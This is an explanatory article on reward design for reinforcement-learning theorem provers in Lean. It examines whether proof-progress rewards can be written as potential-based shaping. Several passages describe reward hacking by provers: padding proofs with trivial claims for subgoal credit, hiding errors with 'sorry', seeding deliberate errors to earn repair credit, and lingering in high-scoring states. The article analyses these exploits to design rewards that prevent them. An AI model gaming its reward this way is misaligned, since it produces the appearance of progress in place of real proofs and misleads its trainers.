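# Can proof-progress rewards in formal theorem proving be written as potential-based shaping?

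## Tactic states, final rewards and rewards for progress

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. The software that checks them is called a proof assistant, and two widely used ones are Lean and Isabelle. For some years, researchers have trained language models to write such proofs, largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. The simplest reward is for a finished proof that the proof assistant accepts. Some systems also reward progress along the way, such as solving part of the problem, removing errors or reaching a position that a learned model rates as promising.

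Rewards for progress in a proof can change what the program learns to do. A 1999 theorem describes one form of extra reward, potential-based shaping, that does not change which behaviour is best. The question is whether progress rewards can take that form.

### Goals and tactics

People usually write Lean proofs as a series of commands, called tactics, rather than in the form that the machine finally checks. A goal is a statement to prove together with the hypotheses available for proving it. Lean's language reference defines a proof state as an ordered list of goals, which researchers who train provers mostly call the tactic state. A tactic either fails or succeeds and leaves a list of new goals, which may be empty. Most tactics affect only the first goal. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

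The tactics build a proof term, a single object that encodes the whole argument. The kernel, a small part of Lean that only checks such terms, then accepts or rejects it. A faulty tactic or a neural network that writes nonsense therefore cannot get a false theorem accepted. A training system still has to guard against proofs that rest on something unproved. Such a proof can use *sorry*, a placeholder that lets Lean compile an unfinished proof with only a warning, or it can declare a new axiom, which the kernel accepts. The standard check is Lean's command *#print axioms*, which lists the axioms that a proof depends on.

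The statement p ∧ q → q ∧ p makes a convenient example. It means that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold, and four tactics prove it:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  exact h.2
  exact h.1
```

The tactic *intro h* moves the assumption p ∧ q into the hypotheses and names it h. Then *constructor* splits the goal q ∧ p into two goals, q and p. The second half of h is a proof of q, so *exact h.2* closes the goal q, and *exact h.1* closes p in the same way.

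| Tactic just applied | Hypothesis | Goals still open | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | p ∧ q → q ∧ p | 1 |
| intro h | h : p ∧ q | q ∧ p | 1 |
| constructor | h : p ∧ q | q, and p | 2 |
| exact h.2 | h : p ∧ q | p | 1 |
| exact h.1 | | none | 0 |

The count of open goals runs 1, 1, 2, 1, 0. It stays at 1 after *intro h*, although the proof has advanced, and rises after *constructor*, which is a good step. It also depends on how much work each tactic does. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, proves the same fact with *intro* followed by the simplifier *simp [h]*, which gives the counts 1, 1, 0. Isabelle keeps a comparable numbered list of subgoals, and the four-step proof gives the same counts there when each step applies one rule, though Isabelle's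 users more often write in a structured style that states the intermediate results.

### Proving as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs its task in a standard form. At each moment the program is in some *state* and chooses an *action*; the environment answers with a new state and a reward. The *policy* is the rule for choosing, which in a modern prover is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. An attempt runs until it reaches a *terminal state*, by proof, failure or timeout. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards scaled down by powers of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

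return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

The *final reward* is the simplest choice of r. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, set it to 1 if a proof passes Lean's check and 0 if it does not. In the example above, the proof is completed by the fourth tactic, so the return from the start is γ³, which is 1 when γ = 1 and 0.729 when γ = 0.9. The two-tactic proof with *simp* returns 0.9 when γ = 0.9, so a discount factor below 1 favours short proofs. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, say that γ = 1 is usual in theorem proving because every attempt ends anyway. AlphaProof favours short proofs in a different way. It gives no final reward and a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the return is minus the number of tactics used, leaving aside goals that split into independent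 branches.

What counts as an action is a separate choice. *Reap* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides recent provers into step-level systems and whole-proof systems.

A step-level system builds a proof one tactic at a time. The policy reads the tactic state and proposes a tactic, Lean runs it, and the resulting tactic state is the next state. Viewed this way, the running example has four decisions and five states. AlphaProof and Reap, a much smaller open system, both work this way. Both use the policy inside a tree search, which tries several tactics from the same state and can return to an earlier state when a line of tactics stops making progress. Once Reap's search has found a candidate proof, the system replays the chosen tactics from the original statement and has Lean validate the result, because a search tree marked as solved may still contain obligations that a tactic deferred.

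A whole-proof system, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 or Kimina-Prover, generates the entire proof of a theorem as one action and receives one reward, so rewarding progress first requires splitting the proof into steps. Kim and Yun do this by having their model write a complete proof and then reading the text as a sequence of tactics. The state is the proof text so far, and each action appends one more tactic. This state differs from the tactic state. Two different openings can leave the same goal p to prove, and they are two states under Kim and Yun's definition but one state for a step-level prover that looks only at the open goals. This difference determines which rewards can be functions of the state.

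### Why provers get paid for progress

A reward for finished proofs only is *sparse*, meaning that almost every action receives no reward. Chen and Jiang describe this as a main obstacle in training on proofs, since every step before a fully correct ending receives 0 and the learner gets very little guidance. Suppose a policy picks a sound tactic nine times out of ten and one bad tactic ruins the attempt. It will finish a fifty-tactic proof about once in 200 tries, and the other 199 will all score 0, whether they went wrong at the first tactic or at the forty-ninth.

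The problem is worse under GRPO, a popular training method that scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same problem. If the whole group fails, every answer's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the final reward. To avoid this, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), who used a close relative of GRPO in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, kept only statements that their starting model could prove in one to four of eight tries. This left about 3,800 statements for one model and 1,700 for another. They also point out that the filter removes hard problems, so the supply of useful training material shrinks as the starting model gets stronger. AlphaProof's reward of −1 per tactic does not solve this by itself, because a useful tactic gets the same −1 as a useless one.

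Hence the *proof-progress reward*, meaning any extra reward for an unfinished proof. It comes in three main kinds.

*Subgoal credit* rewards tactics for closing goals. Ji and colleagues tried a version that counts the goals before and after each tactic and gives a reward of 1 − after/before, or 0 if that is negative. In the running example, *exact h.2* reduces the count from two to one and gets 0.5. They added this credit only when the whole proof succeeded, and it did not help. Their prover solved 67.2% of the miniF2F test set, a standard collection of competition problems, against 68.4% with a plain reward for success or failure. A gap that small on one benchmark is weak evidence about subgoal credit in general.

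An *error-count reward* is given for reducing the number of error messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, Zhang (2025) rewards coding agents for each drop in the number of diagnostic messages from a compiler or type checker. With a weight of 0.5, an edit that removes three messages receives a reward of 1.5. Zhang built the system around Python and intends this reward to supplement the one for completing the task. The idea carries over easily to Lean, which also reports errors when a proof does not compile.

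A *critic score* is a learned model's estimate of how promising an unfinished attempt is. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a search in which a language model rates a proposed subgoal between 0 and 1 five times, and the system averages the ratings. A subgoal can score high without a compiling proof. The system uses these scores only to direct its search. In *Trust the Critic More* (2026), a critic's value for a partial proof is also used to train the prover, and a separate judge grades finished proofs. Reap's critic estimates how much proof search remains from a given tactic state, counting each tactic as one, and learns this from proofs that Lean has verified. Like the critic in *Reward-Oracle MCTS*, it guides the search, here by helping to choose tactics, and provides no reward.

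### Collecting progress instead of proofs

With all three, a prover may learn to collect progress rewards instead of finishing proofs. Suppose a prover earns 0.5 whenever the number of open goals falls and 1 for a finished proof, with no discounting and a limit of twenty tactics. The four-tactic proof above earns 2, since the count falls twice. But Lean's *have* tactic introduces a side claim, which creates a new subgoal according to Lean's *Tactics* chapter. The prover can claim something trivial, which raises the count from one to two, and prove it at once, which lowers the count and earns 0.5. Ten rounds of this use all twenty tactics and earn 5 without proving the theorem. Eight rounds followed by the real proof earn 6, so on a theorem this easy the best policy still finishes the proof, after sixteen pointless tactics. On a theorem that the prover seldom manages to prove, the ten rounds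 may well have the higher expected reward.

The kernel checks the final proof but does not control how the prover uses its attempts, so it cannot prevent this problem. A prover trained under the toy scheme would be no more able than any other to get a false theorem accepted, but it would prove fewer theorems and waste more computation.

It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. For Lean provers, the concern rests mainly on the argument from incentives, and the nearest thing to evidence comes from ordinary programming. *CCrepairBench* (2025) presents a system that trains a model to repair C++ code that does not compile. The system gives no reward until a language model acting as judge has classed the repair as a genuine fix, so a destructive edit earns nothing even if the result compiles. The designers added this check as a precaution, which does not show that a model had actually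 made such edits. Ji and colleagues' condition on subgoal credit has a similar effect because a failed attempt earns none, but it would not stop a prover from padding a successful proof.

There are three views on what the 1999 theorem means for progress rewards. The first is that these rewards can be written as potential-based shaping if designers assign the right number to each state, and that the best policies then stay the best. The second is that the progress rewards now in use do not have that form, even if they could in principle, so the theorem does not guarantee that they preserve the best policies. The third is that this guarantee is unnecessary, because the kernel rejects every false proof and what matters is how many theorems a prover can finish on a given budget.

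## What the shaping theorem guarantees, and on what conditions

Rewarding a program for progress can teach it to collect the reward instead of finishing its task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it learned to circle the starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards cannot cause this.

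Klassen (2016), in a talk on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with the goal at the end. Each move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every move towards the goal earns an extra 3, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives -1, so a rider who goes back and forth forever collects more than one who reaches the goal. The fix is to give the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and add the change in potential to each move's reward. A move forward still earns an extra 3, but a move back now loses 3, so a round trip totals -2, as it did without the extra reward.

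### The theorem and its derivation

Ng and colleagues work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), decision problems of the kind described above in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A potential Φ gives each state a number. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the program trains on the original reward plus F. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with F is also optimal without it, and the other way round. This holds for any Φ, including a badly chosen one. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method".

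The reason is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Take an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, … and ends in s_N after N steps. Every state between the first and the last affects the extra rewards twice. Arriving at sᵢ adds γⁱΦ(sᵢ) to the return, and leaving it one step later subtracts γⁱΦ(sᵢ). The attempt leaves its start without having arrived there, and arrives at its final state without leaving it, so only those two terms survive:

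shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N)

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) derives this form for attempts of finite length. We can check it on the four-tactic proof of p ∧ q → q ∧ p by giving its five tactic states the arbitrary potentials 2, 5, 1, 3 and 0 and setting γ = 0.9.

| Tactic | Φ before | Φ after | Extra reward | Weight | Contribution to return |
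|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intro h | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| constructor | 5 | 1 | −4.1 | 0.9 | −3.69 |
| exact h.2 | 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.81 | 1.377 |
| exact h.1 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0.729 | −2.187 |

The contributions add up to −2, which is −Φ(s₀). The two-tactic proof with *simp* goes straight from the second state to the finished proof. Its extra rewards are 2.5 and −5, which also sum to −2 after discounting (2.5 − 0.9 × 5). Shaping therefore changes the longer proof's return from 0.729 to −1.271 and the shorter proof's from 0.9 to −1.1, so the shorter proof's return is still higher by 0.171.

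### Why the whole ranking survives

Suppose for now that the last term, γᴺΦ(s_N), is zero. Then every attempt from s₀ loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), whatever the policy did along the way. The value of a policy, written V, is its average return over attempts, so it moves by that amount too:

shaped V(s₀) = original V(s₀) − Φ(s₀), for every policy

Shaping preserves the ordering of all policies, which is a stronger result than the theorem's statement about optimal policies. If one prover proves a theorem in 30% of its attempts and another in 20%, their values with γ = 1 are 0.30 and 0.20. With Φ(s₀) = 2 they become −1.70 and −1.80, so the better prover stays ahead by the same margin. Klassen concludes that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, which matters for theorem proving because nobody expects a trained prover to be optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision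 Language Model Guidance* (2026) also states that shaping preserves the ordering of policies, whether or not the potential measures progress correctly.

A prover trains on many theorems, each with its own starting state and potential Φ(s₀). The guarantee still holds, because shaping shifts the average return over the training set by the average starting potential. That shift is the same for every policy, since a policy can't change which theorems are in the set.

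The constant shift also limits how an exact potential can affect training. If GRPO scores each answer by its whole shaped return, all answers to the same problem shift by the same −Φ(s₀). Subtracting the group's average removes this shift, so training proceeds as if there had been no shaping. The extra rewards can make a difference only in a method that assigns credit to individual tactics.

### How an attempt may end

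If attempts never end, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. But proof attempts end, and the policy's choices affect where. Grześ gives an example in which this reverses the best policy. One action ends the attempt in state g₂ with a reward of 100, and another ends it in g₁ with a reward of 0. Φ is 10 at g₂, 1000 at g₁ and 0 at the state where the program chooses. With shaping, the total reward is 100 + 10γ for g₂ and 1000γ for g₁, so the program prefers g₁ for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

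Grześ had earlier proposed giving no extra reward on the last step. The sum then stops at the second-to-last state and leaves that state's potential uncancelled, so the same problem occurs one state earlier.

The correct rule follows from the leftover term. With γ = 1 the term is Φ(s_N), which is the same for all attempts if every terminal state has the same potential C. Klassen's bicycle has a potential of 9 at the goal, which is harmless because the ride can end only there. With γ below 1 the term is γᴺC, which depends on the length of the attempt. If γ = 0.9 and C = 1, the term is 0.729 for an attempt that ends after three tactics and 0.478 for one that ends after seven, so the shaping rewards an early end of any kind. A negative C rewards longer attempts. With γ below 1, C therefore has to be zero unless all attempts have the same length.

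This does not contradict the 1999 theorem. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs* that a terminal state can be modelled as a state that loops back to itself for ever. If that state has potential C, each loop adds a shaping reward of γC − C, and the discounted sum of these rewards exactly cancels γᴺC. Training systems stop adding up rewards when the attempt ends, so they leave these out. Setting the terminal potential to zero has the same effect as including them.

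Grześ treats any state where the training system stops an attempt as terminal, even if the program could have continued, so the rule covers timed-out proofs as well as finished and failed ones. A state where one attempt stops can keep its ordinary potential in attempts that pass through it.

Some researchers choose not to set terminal potentials to zero because, if every reward before the goal is zero too, all attempts that miss the goal have the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore gives up the guarantee and keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an attempt, so that the learner can still tell which failures came closer.

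### What necessity means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states that any other kind of added reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". For each added reward that is not a potential difference, there is some environment, with some original reward, in which it changes the best policy, though it may leave the best policy unchanged in a given environment. The proof constructs the environment to suit the added reward, and Grześ remarks that such proofs depend on handcrafted transition probabilities.

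In a small example, an environment offers two actions, A and B, and both end the attempt. A earns the final reward of 1, B earns 0, and we add an extra reward of 0.3 for B. This extra reward cannot be a potential difference, because both endings have potential zero, so a potential would add the same amount to both actions. A is still the better choice, by 1 to 0.3. But if A succeeds only one time in five, it is worth 0.2 on average and B is worth 0.3, so the same extra reward makes B the better choice even though B never earns the final reward.

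Knowing which tactic states can follow which is not enough, in general, to make rewards other than potential differences safe. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows which transitions are impossible and wants an extra reward that is safe for every original reward and every environment that respects those limits. Potential differences are still the only such rewards, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions can lead to them. Lean meets this condition, at least if one ignores time limits, because the same tactic applied to the same tactic state gives the same result, so two different results must come from two different tactics.

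But the designer of a prover knows much more than that. Lean determines the transitions, and the original reward is the final reward, so neither can be chosen to produce a counterexample. The necessity result therefore leaves open whether a given progress reward misleads a prover in this environment.

### The wider set of harmless changes

For a single, fixed environment, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which changes of reward keep the set of optimal policies. A new reward does so if one can assign each state s a number Ψ(s) such that, for every action,

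average of (new reward + γΨ(next state)) ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal before, and for no others. Ψ is the value function of the new problem. Optimal actions must reach it and all other actions must fall short, by however much. Potential shaping satisfies this, and so does multiplying all rewards by a positive number, but many other changes do too. The extra 0.3 for action B is one of them as long as A always succeeds: set Ψ to 1 at the choice and to 0 at both endings.

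This seems useful to designers of progress rewards, but it has two drawbacks. Checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal in every state. In theorem proving, that means knowing which tactics lead to a proof, which is what the prover is supposed to find out. The condition also guarantees only that the best policies stay best. Suppose three actions succeed with probability 1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the third receives the extra 0.3. The first action is still best, but the third now ranks above the second, so a prover that has not yet discovered the first action will learn to prefer the third to the second, even though the third is less likely to succeed.

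Preserving every comparison, and not just which policy is best, allows far fewer changes to the reward. Skalse and colleagues identify the changes that preserve preferences between all possible mixtures of attempts. In a fixed environment, these are potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, positive scaling, and arbitrary changes to transitions that can never occur. This requirement is stronger than preserving the ranking of policies, since a policy can produce only some of those mixtures. Still, it gives a reason to use potentials that does not depend on an invented environment. How much potentials matter depends on whether the goal is to find the best prover or to compare two imperfect ones.

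### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a potential has the same effect on a learner as a change to its initial Q-values, which are estimates of the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table of these estimates. After each step, the learner adds the reward it received to the discounted best estimate for the next state, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum.

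One such learner receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros. Another receives no shaping rewards and starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Suppose both apply *intro h* in the example above, where Φ goes from 2 to 5 and the original reward is 0. The shaped learner's error is 2.5, which is its extra reward. The unshaped learner's error is 0.9 × 5 minus its old estimate of 2, which is also 2.5. By induction, as long as the two have the same experiences, they make identical corrections and their tables differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so a rule that chooses by comparing actions, such as always taking the highest estimate, makes the same choice for both.

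So in this setting a potential is an initial estimate of how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. A poor estimate can still slow learning. Wiewiora cites results that a learner may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach a goal when the starting values are below the true ones, while in deterministic environments optimistic starting values keep the time polynomial. Klassen notes that if Φ equals the value of each state under the best policy, all the optimal values in the shaped problem become zero. On average, an optimal action then earns nothing and a mistake brings an immediate loss.

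The equivalence applies to tabular learning. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against extending it to neural networks, which today's provers use, or to arbitrary learning rules. Bahrpeyma also reports an experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning with neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policies, but not that a network will find a good one, or how quickly.

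### Where proof search strains the assumptions

The cancellation requires Φ(sᵢ) to have the same value on arriving at a state and on leaving it. A critic that keeps learning may give two different values. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 fix by Devlin and Kudenko, which lets the potential change over time as long as the value used on arrival is reused on departure. Recomputing only one of the two afterwards breaks the cancellation. Φ must also depend only on the state. A score for the proof text therefore works with Kim and Yun's text-based states, but for a step-level prover it may give two values to the same tactic state. This matters more when a search returns to a state it has already visited.

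The derivation also assumes a single sequence of states. Lean's tactic states satisfy this, since *constructor* takes one tactic state to one other. A search that treats the two resulting goals as independent branches goes from one state to two, and which potential terms cancel then depends on how the branches' potentials are combined.

The condition on endings assumes that the training system detects when an attempt ends and gives its last state the right potential. If attempts are limited in tactics or time, any tactic state can be the last.

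Finally, the extra reward must use the same γ as the return. Parr (2024) notes in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, that practitioners sometimes omit γ and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the worked example, reaching the state with potential 5 would then add 5 at full weight, and leaving it would subtract 5 at a weight of 0.9, for a net gain of 0.5 from passing through. With γ = 1 the two formulas are the same.

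## The case that progress can be written as a potential, and which potential it takes

The argument that designers can make progress rewards safe relies on the shaping theorem holding for any potential. If a score depends only on the current state, a trainer can reward changes in the score, rather than the score itself, without changing which policies are best.

### Turning a score into a safe reward

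To convert a score into a potential, the designer picks a number Φ that a program can compute from the state and sets it to zero wherever an attempt ends. The trainer then adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the original reward for each tactic.

Writing the progress reward as a potential removes the gain from the padding trick, in which a prover earned 5 by claiming and proving something trivial ten times. Let Φ be −0.5 times the number of open goals, with γ = 1. The trivial claim raises the count from one to two and earns −0.5, and proving it earns 0.5 back. The two rewards cancel however often the prover repeats the trick, and every attempt at the theorem collects the same total of 0.5 from the extra reward, which is −Φ(start).

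Some progress rewards depend on an event rather than a state. The subgoal credit that Ji and colleagues tried never falls below zero, even when a tactic adds goals, so no score assigned to states can produce it. A trainer can still repair such a reward by subtracting it later. Bahrpeyma describes one such method, Generalized Reward Matching, which Forbes and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which subtracts every bonus before the attempt ends. The schedule for subtracting must not depend on what the prover does afterwards. In the padding example, the prover would earn 5 over ten rounds and lose 5 on the last tactic.

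When γ is below 1, the trainer has to take back more the longer it waits, because later losses are discounted more. If γ = 0.9 and the trainer gives a bonus of 0.5, it must subtract 0.5/0.9¹⁸, or about 3.3, eighteen tactics later to make the total effect on the return exactly zero. The bonus can help only by arriving early, while the learner is still working out which tactics to try.

So safety is easy to obtain on paper. What remains is to find a potential that also points the prover in the right direction.

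### Counting open goals

The most obvious potential for subgoal credit is Φ = −(number of open goals), which a trainer can read from Lean. *LeanTree* (2025), a tool for running proof search, returns the states that result from each tactic and can separate a state into its independent goals. A finished proof has no open goals, so its potential is zero without any adjustment.

The table shows the extra rewards for the four-tactic proof of p ∧ q → q ∧ p with γ = 1. It also shows the rewards from a better potential, Φ = −(tactics still needed), where each tactic may apply only one rule.

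| Tactic | Open goals afterwards | Reward from counting goals | Tactics still needed afterwards | Reward from counting tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | | 4 | |
| intro h | 1 | 0 | 3 | +1 |
| constructor | 2 | −1 | 2 | +1 |
| exact h.2 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| exact h.1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | 1 | | 4 |

Both totals equal −Φ(start), as the theorem requires. But counting goals gives *intro h* nothing and *constructor* a loss, although both are correct steps. Suppose a learner tries *constructor* once and, on another attempt, a pointless tactic that copies the hypothesis h under a new name. Copying leaves one goal open and earns 0. If neither attempt gets further, the learner becomes more likely to copy. It learns that *constructor* was worth the loss only when some attempt goes on to close the two new goals.

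The same thing happens on a larger scale with any tactic that splits a problem into cases. A case analysis that turns one goal into five earns −4 immediately. A goal count also treats all goals alike, so a prover that closes four easy goals out of five earns +4 even if the fifth is as hard as the original theorem.

The scale of the potential matters too. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a learner's first rewards have the right sign. If reaching the goal earns 1, everything else earns 0 and the learner's estimates start at zero, Φ should lie between 0 and 1 in every state where the attempt can continue. Setting Φ to minus the number of open goals breaks this rule. With two goals open Φ is −2, so giving up, which takes Φ to zero, earns a shaping reward of 2. The potential 1/(1 + open goals)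 follows the rule and ranks the states in the same order. Giving up with two goals open then gives a shaping reward of −1/3, while *exact h.1* earns −1/2 from shaping and 1 from the final reward, a total of 1/2. The reward for *constructor* is still negative, at −1/6.

Another way to credit subgoals is to count those already proved. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to name intermediate states on the way to a goal and used a potential that rises each time the learner reaches the next one. In navigation through rooms, a pinball game and a robot picking task, this potential led to faster learning than no shaping or randomly chosen subgoals. It also beat a simpler potential that is high only at the subgoal itself. The simpler one gives the learner a bonus on arrival and takes it away on the next step, which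 leaves little incentive to go on.

The counterpart in theorem proving is a list of intermediate statements that a person or another model writes before the attempt. Each statement counts once, and trivial claims that are not on the list earn nothing. Okudo and Yamada's potential depends on the history of the attempt, and they show that the usual cancellation still holds, because the potential is computed from the same history on arriving at a state and on leaving it. In Lean the trainer may not need the history, because a side claim the prover has proved stays among the hypotheses, where the trainer can see it, unless a later tactic removes it. The weakness of the list is that a prover that finds a better route gets no credit along the way.

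### Counting the tactics still needed

The potential Φ = −(tactics still needed) gives +1 for every correct step in the example, including *constructor*. Padding the proof with a trivial claim yields no net reward, because stating the claim makes the remaining proof one tactic longer and earns −1, and proving it earns +1.

When goals don't split into branches, Φ equals the best return available from a state under AlphaProof's reward of −1 per tactic, since both are minus the length of the shortest proof from there. With this shaping added, a tactic on a shortest proof earns −1 + 1 = 0, one that leaves the remaining proof the same length earns −1, and one that makes it longer by one earns −2. Klassen describes this pattern for a potential equal to the best achievable return.

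The final reward leads to a different ideal potential. If a finished proof earns 1 and γ = 1, the best achievable return is 1 in every provable state and 0 in every other state. A potential with those values gives a shaping reward of 0 for a step that keeps the goal provable and −1 for a step that makes it unprovable. Kim and Yun suggest a related potential that increases with the prover's chance of success. A potential based on counting tactics also favors short proofs, which affects where the learner looks first but, by the theorem, not which policies are best.

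The number of tactics a proof still needs also depends on which tactics the prover may use. If it can use *simp [h]*, one tactic finishes the proof after *intro h*. Applying *constructor* instead leaves two goals, which need two tactics if each tactic closes one. The rewards along the four-tactic proof become +1, −1, +1 and +1. The penalty for *constructor* is justified this time, because the step leads away from the shortest proof.

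Discounting distorts the rewards further. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a proof still needs fifty tactics. A correct step earns 50 − 0.9 × 49 = 5.9. A step that achieves nothing earns 5, and one that makes the remaining proof five tactics longer still earns 0.5. The reward is negative only if a step makes the remaining proof at least six tactics longer. Müller and Kudenko show that this problem affects continuous potentials in general. Small setbacks can earn positive rewards where the potential is negative, and small improvements can earn negative rewards where it is positive. The shaping rewards still cancel in total, so the best policy doesn't change, but a learner that follows the sign of the immediate reward can be misled.

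Their remedy is a potential that grows exponentially as the number of remaining tactics falls. With Φ = e^(−tactics needed) and γ = 0.9, a step that reduces the tactics needed from three to two earns about 0.07, and a step that achieves nothing from the same state earns about −0.005, so progress is rewarded and a wasted step is penalized. The drawback is that the rewards almost vanish far from the end of the proof, since Φ is only about 2 × 10⁻²² with fifty tactics to go. The sign problem does not arise at γ = 1.

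Even a perfect potential does not ensure fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave a table-based learner the exact best achievable return as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When its estimates started at zero, it learned quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not found a good route after 100,000 steps. With estimates starting at 1, every action, including the best, turns out worse than estimated, so the learner must try them all several times. With estimates starting at −1, it may settle on the first poor action it tries, because that action turns out better than estimated. Language models do not keep such tables, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that whether a potential is accurate and whether a given learner can use it are separate questions.

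The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute the number of tactics still needed, except for very small theorems, because that requires finding the shortest proof, which is harder than finding a proof of any length. If a state has no proof, the number does not exist, and the designer has to choose a large value instead. In practice, the only way to use this potential is to train a model to estimate it.

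### Counting errors across repair rounds

An error count needs a different kind of state, a draft of the whole proof. If each rewrite of the draft is an action, Φ = −(errors in the draft) is a potential. This requires a system that revises its proofs, since one that writes the whole proof in a single action has no second draft to compare with the first. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes provers that put Lean's error messages into the prompt and rewrite the proof over several rounds, which can be much more efficient than starting afresh each time.

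Repair produces finished proofs often enough for such sequences to be worth having. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) tested a search that can try to repair a failed tactic a limited number of times. On one set of problems from Lean Workbook, a collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, repair raised the number of theorems proved from 21 to 39, including all of the original 21. The experiment repaired single tactics and did not reward progress, so it supports using repair but is not evidence for a progress reward.

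Suppose four successive drafts have 5, 2, 4 and 0 errors. With γ = 1, the three rewrites earn +3, −2 and +4, for a total of 5, which is the number of errors in the first draft. A prover that starts with one error and fixes it earns only 1. Because the prover writes the first draft itself, it can earn more by making more errors there and then fixing them.

The shaping theorem does not allow this, because it requires a starting state that the policy cannot choose. This can be fixed by starting one step earlier, at the bare theorem statement, and giving that state a fixed potential such as zero. Writing the first draft then earns −5, and the four rewards add up to 0. If the first draft has one error, writing it earns −1 and fixing the error earns +1, which also add up to 0. The error count is safe only if the trainer penalizes the errors in the first draft.

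Even then, the error count can be a poor measure of progress. In Lean, a failing tactic usually stops its tactic block, so one early mistake may hide several later ones. Fixing it can leave the count unchanged or raise it, even though the draft has improved. The count can also fall without progress, because Lean does not count the placeholder *sorry* as an error. A prover can therefore bring the count to zero by replacing every broken passage with *sorry*. Under the potential, it loses that gain if errors return when it attempts the passages again, but until then an empty draft ranks above an almost finished one. A designer can avoid this by counting each *sorry* as an error.

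*VERITAS* (2026) suggests an alternative to counting mistakes. When Lean rejects a draft, the system keeps the top-level steps before the failing line, has Lean confirm them, and turns them into a new state whose goal is the one Lean reports. A critic then gives this state a value between 0 and 1, which VERITAS uses only to guide its search. A potential defined on this state would not depend on the number of mistakes later in the draft, because the state is an ordinary tactic state.

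### Scores from a critic

The reason to reward the change in a progress score, instead of the score itself, is clearest with critics. Suppose a critic gives 0.9 to a state that is one tactic from the end of the proof, and the trainer uses the score as the reward after every tactic. A prover that reaches this state with seventeen tactics left in its budget can use them all on harmless steps that keep the score at 0.9, for a total reward of 17 × 0.9 = 15.3. Finishing the proof gives a reward of 1. If the reward is the change in the score, the harmless steps add nothing.

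A critic that predicts the number of remaining tactics creates the opposite incentive, to give up early, if the reward after each tactic is minus the prediction. In the running example, the four correct tactics would receive −3, −2, −1 and 0. Including the final reward of 1, the full proof totals −5, while giving up after *intro h* totals −3. Rewarding the decrease in the prediction instead gives +1 for each tactic, as in the table above.

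Leaving out the discount factor brings back part of the first problem. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model to estimate a robot's progress on a task. They show that when γ is below 1 and the reward is the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the total discounted reward equals a constant plus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the scores of all later states. The robot therefore gains by staying where the score is high. In tests on three real tasks, robots trained with the policy-invariant form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), succeeded 85.0% of the time, and those trained without it succeeded 41.3% of the time. The robots trained without it learned to reach states that were good enough and stay there.

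That is a large difference, but it comes from robotics, and the setting differs from Lean in an important way. Tan and colleagues' system also uses the progress model to decide when a task is complete, counting any estimate of 0.95 or more as success. In Lean, the kernel decides whether a proof is complete, so lingering near the end can never count as a proof.

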